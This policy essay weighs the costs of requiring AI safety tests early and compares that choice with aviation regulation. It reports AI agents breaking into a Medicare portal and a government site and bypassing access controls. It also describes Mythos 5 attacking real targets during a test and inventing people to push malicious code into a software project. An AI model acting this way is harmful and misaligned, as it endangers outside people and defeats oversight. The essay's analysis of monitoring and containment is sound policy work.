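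Acting early has drawbacks too. Companies spend money and staff time on compliance, and some of that would otherwise have gone to better safety work. Customers may trust a weak test too much, and a poor method may remain in use. Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the staffing cost. In the spring of 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. At an assumed $400,000 each, 150 engineers would cost $60 million a year, but most of the teams had finished by early summer.

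### A simple cost model

Let *p* be the chance of a serious harm in a given year and *H* its cost if it happens, so that *pH* is the expected harm. A required tool averts a share *e* of that harm. Compliance costs *C*, and false assurance costs *F*, for example because customers who trust the test drop other precautions. Requiring the tool this year pays if

*pHe* > *C* + *F*

The dollar figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a $10 billion harm, so the expected annual harm, *pH*, is $500 million. A tool that averts 20% of that expected harm saves $100 million a year. If compliance costs $60 million a year, the rule has a net benefit of $10 million when false assurance costs $30 million, but a net loss of $20 million when false assurance costs $60 million.

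So a tool can be worth requiring even if it misses 80% of the harm, or a bad bargain even if it averts $100 million of it. Which is true here depends on *F*, which nobody has measured. To break even, the tool has to avert at least 18% of the harm in the favourable case and 24% in the unfavourable one. No one can currently measure how much harm a safety test averts precisely enough to tell 18% from 24%, so we can't use the model to decide close cases.

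The figures change much more if using the tool improves it. Suppose a legal duty to use the tool exposes its flaws, so that it reaches *e* = 60% a year sooner. In that year it prevents $300 million of harm instead of $100 million. The extra $200 million would cover ten years of losses at $20 million a year. But a rule that kept a weak method in use and delayed the better tool by a year would lose the same $200 million. In this example, the rule's effect on how fast the tool improves matters far more than the compliance cost.

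False assurance also does more harm as the danger grows, because people who relax their guard have more to lose. In the example, the $30 million it adds is 6% of the expected harm, and $60 million is 12%. If *g* stands for this percentage, the rule's net value is *pH*(*e* − *g*) − *C*. A larger danger therefore strengthens the case for the rule when *e* is larger than *g*, and weakens it when *g* is larger. At an expected harm of $5 billion a year, the rule still gains $340 million if *g* is 12%. But a deception test that averted 5% of the harm and added 10% through misplaced trust would lose $85 million a year at the lower level of danger and $310 million at the higher. People who argue that the stakes are too high to wait therefore need to show that the tool averts more harm than it adds through false assurance.

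Lighter duties can be worthwhile in this model even if they prevent little harm. An incident-reporting rule that averted only 5% of the harm would save $25 million a year. If it cost $5 million a year and gave nobody false confidence, its net benefit would be $20 million a year, twice that of the required test in the favourable case.

In this model, companies may not adopt a worthwhile tool by themselves, because they pay *C* while other people bear most of *H*. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would benefit by $10 million from a tool that cost it $60 million, and would sensibly decline it.

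### The value of waiting

So far the model treats each year separately, as though a government could drop a bad rule at the end of any year. But laws are hard to repeal, and agencies and companies hire staff and build software around them. When a decision is hard to reverse, putting it off until more is known has some value, which economists call option value.

Suppose that the 20% in the example is an average of two equally likely possibilities, and that a year of study will show which is true. Either the tool averts 38% of the harm and the rule gains $100 million a year, or it averts 2% and the rule loses $80 million a year. Over ten years, a permanent rule adopted now has an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $800 million, for an average gain of $100 million. A government that waits a year and adopts the rule only if the tool is good has an even chance of gaining $900 million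 over the remaining nine years or gaining nothing, for an average gain of $450 million.

Waiting looks much better than adopting a permanent rule, mostly because a permanent rule can't be repealed. If the government adopts the rule now and can repeal it after a year, it risks only one year's loss, and the average gain is $460 million.

Harm can be irreversible too. Stolen data can't be recalled, and a lasting harm affects people every year afterwards. In the right-hand column of the table, the expected harm is assumed to be ten times as large for this reason, with false assurance still at 6% of it.

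| Choice | Ten-year gain if expected harm is $500m a year | Ten-year gain if expected harm is $5bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | $100m | $6,400m |
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule only if the tool is good | $450m | $6,930m |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if the tool is poor | $460m | $7,570m |

Waiting is worth four and a half times as much as a permanent rule if the harm is the smaller one, but only 8% more if it is the larger one, because a year without a good tool then costs much more. The repealable rule is worth more than waiting in both cases, by $10 million with the smaller harm and $640 million with the larger.

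Waiting has this value only if somebody studies the tool in the meantime. If the government knows no more after a year than before, it faces the same gamble with nine years left instead of ten, and has lost $10 million on average by waiting. The figures in the table also hold only if the government can use what it learns. A catastrophe that nobody could recover from would make later knowledge useless, so the worse the possible harm, the less a government should count on deciding later.

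### Learning while the danger grows

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a danger of that kind, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. The regulator doesn't know how effectively safety research reduces the risk.

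"Delay" in this paper means slowing AI development. But when a government delays a testing rule, development usually continues, so the danger grows in the meantime.

Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Without safety research, the final model alone would pose a monthly risk 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. This takes about 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving, if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year allowed. If safety research is much less than 60% as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can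 satisfy both promises.

Under one policy that can work, the company spends the first year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so it can keep to the delayed schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and receive nothing until month 30.

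Gan also calculates the value of a month's pause. In the simplest case, where the company resumes the same path afterwards, the value is *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the rate at which a month of research reduces later risk, *A* is the total risk still ahead, and *w* is the risk of running the current model for another month. At the start of the scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of accumulated risk. (This scale adds up monthly risks, so it can exceed 1.) By month 16 the value is negative, because the current model is dangerous and little later risk remains for research to reduce.

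Slowing down can do harm if safety research produces no knowledge. In one version, limits on the computing power used to make models more capable raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous stage.

Very little of this concerns evaluation. Gan counts testing as one part of safety research and assumes that outside assessors can measure the monthly risk, though Gan acknowledges this is idealised. No current test can produce such a number, so a government can't use the paper to decide whether to require a particular test. The paper's percentages also follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, far below 75%.

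For rules on testing, it is still useful to compare what a government learns by waiting with the exposure to danger in the meantime. Waiting helps if the tools improve faster than the danger grows, which a government can check. Given how quickly a model solved AISI's Zero Energy test, waiting for a hacking test that models won't soon solve is unlikely to work.

### What a law would have changed in the Medicare case

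The delays after the Medicare breach can be worked out from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell anyone in the government. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

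A duty to report would have shortened only the second gap. California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident (National Law Review, *Client Alert*, 2026). Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. If monitoring had caught the breach within a day, the deadline would have been 5 July, more than two months before OpenAI actually notified Australia. So the larger gain would have come from requiring OpenAI to monitor the agent.

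The wording of the duty also matters. SB 53 mainly covers stolen models, deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls. The Medicare breach seems to fit none of these. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the July hack of Hugging Face either.

Australia was also badly prepared to receive the warning. OpenAI sent it to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting law should therefore name someone whose job is to read the reports. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that officials are investigating why the government's own systems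 missed the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records. But the flaw described in OpenAI's email let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed a vulnerability only in mid-September. Anyone else who found the flaw that summer could have used it, and this risk was probably the most serious consequence of the delay.

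Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against hacking. That would need no new tools. But in November the Australian Federal Police said they had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Criminal law can also be enforced only after somebody notices a break-in.

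### OpenAI's 19 published cases

There were other lapses besides the Medicare breach. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not find or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four cases it added in October had all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct, which may have taught it that breaking in is rewarded. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026).

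OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from scores. The speed of these changes suggests they did not require a scientific breakthrough. A law could have required both in the spring, and the internet block might have prevented several of the cases.

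Monitoring alone would have prevented fewer, because a monitor may flag an action only after it is complete, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns software developers. After-the-fact monitoring therefore has a lower *e* in the cost model than its detection rate suggests. It can still limit the damage and stop behaviour that a model might otherwise repeat for months.

The 19 cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because they include only those OpenAI found and chose to publish. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia as saying that the company's disclosure process "remains internal and voluntary". A legal duty to disclose would stop companies from choosing which known cases to publish, though it would not reveal cases nobody found.

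OpenAI itself now wants a law of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI already does this monitoring, so the change would add little to its burden and might add more to its rivals'. The requirement would still have applied to the Medicare breach, which, like the Hugging Face hack, happened too early for a pre-release test to catch.

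Pre-release tests can miss behaviour even when a company runs them before using a model internally. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day was too short to reproduce what the model might do on long tasks with network access.

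### When the test itself does the damage

A hacking test run by UK AISI in July put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, in 10 of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm from any of the actions, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

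AISI's own choices contributed. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents open internet access, to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. Many testers did the same, and UK AISI says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The agents also had no instructions on acceptable internet use. AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring.

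Private testers have made similar mistakes. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, meant to keep its test environment off the internet but misconfigured it. The test's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site, according to OpenAI (2026).

The cost model therefore needs another term, *T*, for harm that testing causes, and requiring the tool is worthwhile only if *pHe* exceeds *C* + *F* + *T*. In the favourable example, a *T* above $10 million would make the rule a net loss. Compulsory testing would also mean more runs. If 24 new frontier models a year each went through 43 hacking runs, as Mythos 5 did, there would be 1,032 runs a year. Under July's conditions, about 30 of them would go out of bounds if every model behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 1 of its 35 runs. About 216 would do so if every model behaved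 like Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in 9 of its 43.

Better containment should reduce those numbers a great deal. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a sealed environment with no internet access by default. Before a test, the tester should check that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and a monitor should end any run that breaks them. AISI is making similar changes and no longer gives models internet access by default. These rules need far less new science than a test for deception, so a legislature could require them of government and private testers now.

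Containment makes tests less accurate. A model without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have the internet, and an obviously sealed environment gives the model another clue that it is being tested. Some tests will still need a connection. AISI now plans to justify each one, which seems a better default than allowing or banning them all.

AISI learned something from the flawed July test that a safer test might not have revealed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic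 has since used simulations to compare newer models. eWeek reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Some of that fall may be because the newer model is better at recognising tests.

Lessons like these could raise *e* sooner, and they came from running a flawed test and publishing what went wrong. But the testers learned them by exposing people who had never agreed to take part. A government that makes such tests compulsory should bring in the containment rules first, or at the latest on the same day.

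## How does aviation certify safety equipment, and has it ever required equipment early?

People who want AI models tested before release often point to aviation, as Amodei did when he compared blocking a model to grounding an unsafe aircraft. Aviation regulators demand extensive proof before a new aircraft can carry passengers. But they have also ordered airlines to install warning devices that still gave many false alarms. In 1989, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required a device that nobody had yet built.

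### How a new aircraft wins approval

Each airframe, engine and propeller design needs its own type certificate from the FAA. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules the design has to meet and how the company will show compliance, whether by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The company then produces the evidence, and either the FAA or company employees acting on the FAA's behalf check it. The type certificate covers only the design, so the factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals.

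Much of the evidence concerns failures. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and sort the failures by how much harm they would do. A failure that would do more harm has to be rarer.

| Effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to losing control | 1 in 10 million | B |
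| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

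Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A single such sensor fails far too often to meet the limit.

This method doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the company wrote and tested the program. DO-178C, the industry's standard since 2011, requires more work at each higher level in the table. At the top level, the company must trace every requirement to code and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code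 that serves no requirement counts against the company even if it works. Engineers must also show how the software handles invalid inputs or poor sensor data (Military Aerospace, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*).

When an aircraft design includes a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes extra rules called special conditions. It did this in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 this happened twice, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft.

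Because of cases like this, the FAA keeps supervising a design after approving it, a duty known as continued airworthiness. Manufacturers must report certain failures for as long as the aircraft fly. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change every aircraft of that type. The 787 returned to service in April 2013 under a directive that required a redesigned battery installation.

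### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. When investigators examined the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were part of this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

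Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots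 would cope with the other alarms the same sensor fault would set off.

During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about the finished system to assess it independently.

The inquiries disagreed about delegation. The House committee condemned "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, in which 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA should keep the system and improve it. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation, gave the FAA a say over which individuals could do the work, and banned companies from interfering with them. This seems a sensible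 compromise, because the FAA could not have replaced 1,500 specialists quickly. Even so, delegation is safe only if the regulator understands the design well enough to challenge a severity rating.

The FAA's supervision after approval also failed. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

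### Approving a device and requiring airlines to carry it

Certification determines whether an aircraft is safe to fly with a given device. Regulators decide separately whether every airline must carry that device, sometimes before certification and sometimes after.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989) describes how the FAA approves safety equipment. The FAA publishes a technical standard order, which sets a device's minimum performance but leaves the design to manufacturers. To install the device, an airline then needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves the change to a particular aircraft model. One certificate can cover all of an airline's identical Boeing 727s, but supposedly identical aircraft often differ slightly, and each difference may require more engineering work.

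None of this obliges anyone to buy the device unless the FAA also issues an operating rule, which forbids airlines to fly certain aircraft without it. Legislators can confuse the two steps. In 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to complete "certification" of a collision-avoidance system within 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, pointed out that the order was ambiguous, because the FAA can approve a performance standard before anyone has tested it in flight.

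### Flight recorders

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American aviation safety rules, first required airliners to carry flight recorders in the early 1940s. No suitable recorder existed, and wartime shortages held up development. The board postponed the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944. It issued another rule in 1947 but withdrew it the next year because there was still no suitable recorder. In 1957, once it was satisfied that suitable recorders were available, the board issued a lasting rule that required large airliners flying above 25,000 feet to carry one by July 1958.

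The first compulsory recorders were crude devices that scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil. They had to survive an impact of only 100 g, or 100 times the force of gravity. Regulators later raised the impact requirement to 1,000 g, and began requiring cockpit voice recorders in 1966. Investigators struggled for years to explain two Boeing 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, partly because the recorders had stored so few measurements. In 1997 the FAA ordered that new airliners record up to 88 kinds of data.

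A flight recorder gives no warnings, so it has no false-alarm rate, and nobody can easily measure how many accidents it has prevented. It improves safety only when investigators learn something from it and somebody acts on that. A poor recorder is also fairly harmless, because having it on board doesn't change how the crew flies.

### The ground proximity warning system

A ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounds an alarm when a crew is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, a few airlines began fitting it voluntarily in the early 1970s, but most did not. The first models sensed terrain only with a radar altimeter pointed straight down, so they could not detect a mountain ahead.

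On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA's rule requiring ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) on large turbine-powered airliners is dated 18 December. A House subcommittee had already held a hearing on the device in September, according to the listing for the Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee's *Oversight of FAA, ground proximity warning system* (1974), so the crash probably hastened a rule that was already under discussion.

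Airlines had until 1 December 1975 to comply. The FAA issued the rule without a binding technical standard for the device. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, an amendment issued in May 1975, added one less than seven months before the deadline. Airlines that had already installed approved units could use them until January 1977, and then had to modify or replace any that did not meet the standard. One commenter complained that this penalised operators who had acted before they had to. The FAA replied that allowing indefinite use of units that did not meet the standard would not be in the public interest. It later let airlines apply for an extension of the December deadline if they could show good cause.

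The NTSB welcomed the rule but thought the device was incomplete. In February 1975, it pointed out that more than half of major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened during the approach to landing, where the device had limitations. The NTSB asked for an extra alarm that would sound when an aircraft sank below the radio beam guiding it to the runway, and the FAA later required one.

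False alarms were a serious problem at first. In 1981 the NTSB reported Boeing's finding that unwanted warnings had at one stage occurred on one in every 10 approaches. Boeing thought this helped explain why crews reacted slowly. Research suggested that people normally respond to a critical warning in one to four seconds, but recordings from aircraft showed delays of 5 to 15 seconds or longer. The alarm could also be hard to interpret. In 1979 the NTSB noted that the standard did not require a unit to identify the cause of a warning, although at least one manufacturer already sold a model that announced "sink rate" or "terrain".

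The device still seems to have saved many lives. AOPA reports that the American rate of such crashes fell sharply after airlines introduced it. Air traffic controllers also gained a low-altitude warning system in the same decade, so GPWS does not account for the whole decline.

The FAA was slow to improve the rule. In 1992 the NTSB complained that the technical standard had not changed since May 1976, although manufacturers had improved the equipment substantially. The rule also left out some aircraft that needed the device. According to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), a 1978 extension to smaller commuter and charter aircraft covered jets but omitted turboprops, which experts generally believed could climb away from danger more easily. Accident studies later showed that GPWS could have prevented many turboprop crashes too, and the FAA included these aircraft in 1992.

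In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane carried the required ground proximity warning system (GPWS), but the warning came too late. By then, advances in terrain mapping had made possible a better system that could detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. Two studies for the FAA examined crashes from 1985 to 1995 and estimated that the new system could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. Those estimates were made with hindsight and assume that crews would have responded properly. The FAA required the new system in March 2000, a little over 25 years after the first GPWS rule.

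Even the newer systems gave seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one in British data from April 2005 to March 2006, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. Regulators kept the requirement anyway, because a crew can usually respond to a false warning by climbing, with little harm.

### TCAS II and the trials before it

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends out radio signals, and uses the replies from nearby aircraft's transponders to calculate how soon the aircraft could meet. A traffic advisory shows the crew where to look. TCAS II, the version for airliners, can also issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit either movement. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate their advisories so that the manoeuvres are opposite.

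American work on collision avoidance systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s, several manufacturers had built devices that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because, according to the FAA's guide to TCAS II, they would have raised too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports and protected only against aircraft that carried the same equipment. In 1981 the FAA chose TCAS, which could use the transponders that most aircraft already had.

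One critic, James Pope, told the FAA that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while it developed TCAS, and that a rival system was ready. The FAA replied that Congress's auditors had investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them.

On 31 August 1986, an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. In December 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to finish developing TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system, within 18 months and to have airlines install it within another 30 months. The law covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and its timetable implied an installation deadline of 30 December 1991.

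By then, the system had flown for roughly 2,000 hours on scheduled flights by one airline, Piedmont. For the first 900 hours, in 1982, observers watched the displays, which were hidden from the pilots. In the second trial, in 1987, pilots could act on the system's advice. The FAA had also run millions of computer simulations.

TCAS II alone might not have prevented the Cerritos crash. The private aircraft's transponder did not report altitude, so the system could have shown the airline crew that the aircraft was nearby but could not have issued instructions to climb or descend. The 1987 law therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace.

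### Why the FAA did not wait for the last trials

When the FAA wrote the detailed rule, many commenters asked it to wait for trials with airline pilots to finish, but it refused. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) reports on the first of these trials, in which two United Airlines aircraft flew 2,066 hours. TCAS II gave 933 traffic advisories and 68 resolution advisories. The FAA argued that any fundamental problem would have shown up early, and none had.

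That argument is sound for common problems but weak for rare ones. By the rule of three used earlier for AI tests, 2,066 hours without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 690 hours or so.

The trial units also had a known flaw. If the other aircraft changed course after a resolution advisory, TCAS II could mark its own advice invalid and leave the crew to avoid the other aircraft on their own. Engineers had written a correction, but the trial units did not include it. One manufacturer complained that nobody had yet tested equipment like the units airlines would buy, and the FAA promised to test production units in flight.

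An advisory almost never meant that a collision was about to happen. United's crews received a resolution advisory about once every 30 hours. At that rate, the 3,365 existing aircraft that the FAA expected the rule to cover would receive about 277,000 a year if each flew 2,500 hours, an assumed figure. Only two midair collisions involving large airliners had occurred in American airspace in the previous 15 years. Many of the advisories would still have been useful, since aircraft can come dangerously close without hitting.

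The financial case was uncertain too. The FAA estimated that TCAS II would cost large airlines $583 million over 15 years. It expected two to seven collisions in that time without further measures, and valued preventing them at $207 million to $724 million. At about $103 million per collision, the rule would pay for itself only if it prevented at least six. The FAA said it had not made the estimate to justify the rule, because Congress had already decided that the rule was in the public interest.

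### A deadline that became a field trial

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress in 1989 to allow more time and to evaluate TCAS II on a fairly large scale first. *Public Law 101-236* (1989) ordered a one-year evaluation in normal service, to begin by the end of 1990, and let the FAA extend the installation deadline by up to two years.

*Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) set out the FAA's schedule for phasing in TCAS II. Airlines with more than 30 of the aircraft covered had to equip 20% of them by the end of 1990. All American airlines had to reach 50% by the end of 1991 and 100% by the end of 1993. The first 20% provided the data for the evaluation. The extra time also let airlines fit TCAS II during routine maintenance, without diverting mechanics from other safety work.

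Some commenters wanted airlines with fewer than 50 such aircraft left out of the early stages. The FAA refused because exempting them would have put airlines that complied at a competitive disadvantage. It allowed waivers where an airline could show that installation was impracticable, and it required foreign airlines to meet only the final deadline.

### What service revealed about TCAS II

Airlines began using the first production version in June 1990, and wider use soon exposed faults. A revision in May 1993 reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off. It also corrected an error in the logic for manoeuvres that cross another aircraft's altitude.

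Earlier analysis of radar data had suggested that in 90% of cases aircraft would need to climb or descend less than 300 feet to follow an advisory. In service, pilots often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work and could bring aircraft closer together. Version 7.0, approved in December 1997, issued fewer advisories and guided pilots back sooner.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system. The Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS II could reverse its instructions in some encounters, but it did not detect that this one needed a reversal.

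A similar near-collision had happened in Japan in 2001. According to the FAA's guide, pilots in both cases had flown in the opposite direction to the advice. Version 7.1 improved the logic for reversing an instruction and replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "Level off, level off". The standard for version 7.1 was approved in June 2008, more than seven years after the near-collision in Japan. The FAA expected older versions to stay in use for the foreseeable future.

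FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS II would reduce near-collisions to less than 10% of the number without it. They also found that the system would cause a few near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened. These results come largely from simulation and depend on pilots following the system's advice.

Accident records are harder to use because collisions were already rare. After the 1993 deadline, no large American airliner was in a fatal midair collision in the United States until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. They were too close to the ground for TCAS II to issue climb or descend instructions. At the earlier rate of two collisions in 15 years, the chance of 31 years without one would have been about 2%. So the risk very probably fell, but better air traffic control and the new transponder rule contributed, and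 nobody can say exactly how much of the drop was due to TCAS II.

### TCAS I, required before anyone had built one

The 1989 rule also required smaller airliners, those with 10 to 30 seats, to carry TCAS I by February 1995. TCAS I shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions, and no manufacturer had yet built one. The FAA admitted that nobody could yet judge whether any of the proposed designs would work as required, but it believed the task was well within manufacturers' abilities. It extended the compliance period from five years to six.

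By early 1994 the TCAS I programme was more than 18 months late, according to complaints from the regional airlines' association summarised in the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS I* (1994). The FAA had originally estimated that the equipment would cost $12,300 per aircraft. Airlines were now hearing figures as high as $80,000, and the FAA was using $35,000. The FAA proposed postponing the deadline to March 1997. The pilots' union wanted a delay of only 12 months, after which airlines that could not get TCAS I would have to fit TCAS II.

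The final rule gave airlines until 31 December 1995. Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that the FAA had dropped the 1997 date because of safety concerns. The requirement therefore led to a new device, less than 11 months after the original deadline but at almost three times the expected price.

### How much proof came first

The early flight recorder rules failed because there was no suitable recorder to install. TCAS I did not exist either when the FAA required it, but it was a simpler relative of TCAS II, which airlines were already flying. GPWS and TCAS II had worked on airline flights before regulators required them. So regulators wanted some proof that the basic technology worked and was unlikely to do more harm than good, but they did not wait for a low rate of false alarms, a finished standard or evidence of fewer accidents.

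Waiting would have helped very little with some flaws. If each aircraft flies 2,500 hours a year, the American airliner fleet flies as many hours in about two hours as United's two aircraft flew in their six-month trial. Only a fleet of that size would quickly reveal a fault that appears once in a million flight hours. However, engineers already knew about the missing correction in the trial units and could test it before airlines bought the equipment.

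Regulators could also accept imperfect devices because the devices were added to aircraft that already had type certificates. Pilots and controllers kept their existing duties, and the FAA did not relax any other safety rule for aircraft that had an alarm.

Requiring a device early did not guarantee that its standard would improve. Congress ordered an in-service evaluation of TCAS II, and the device's standard went through three major revisions between 1989 and 2008. The standard for GPWS stayed the same for more than 15 years while manufacturers sold better equipment than the law required.

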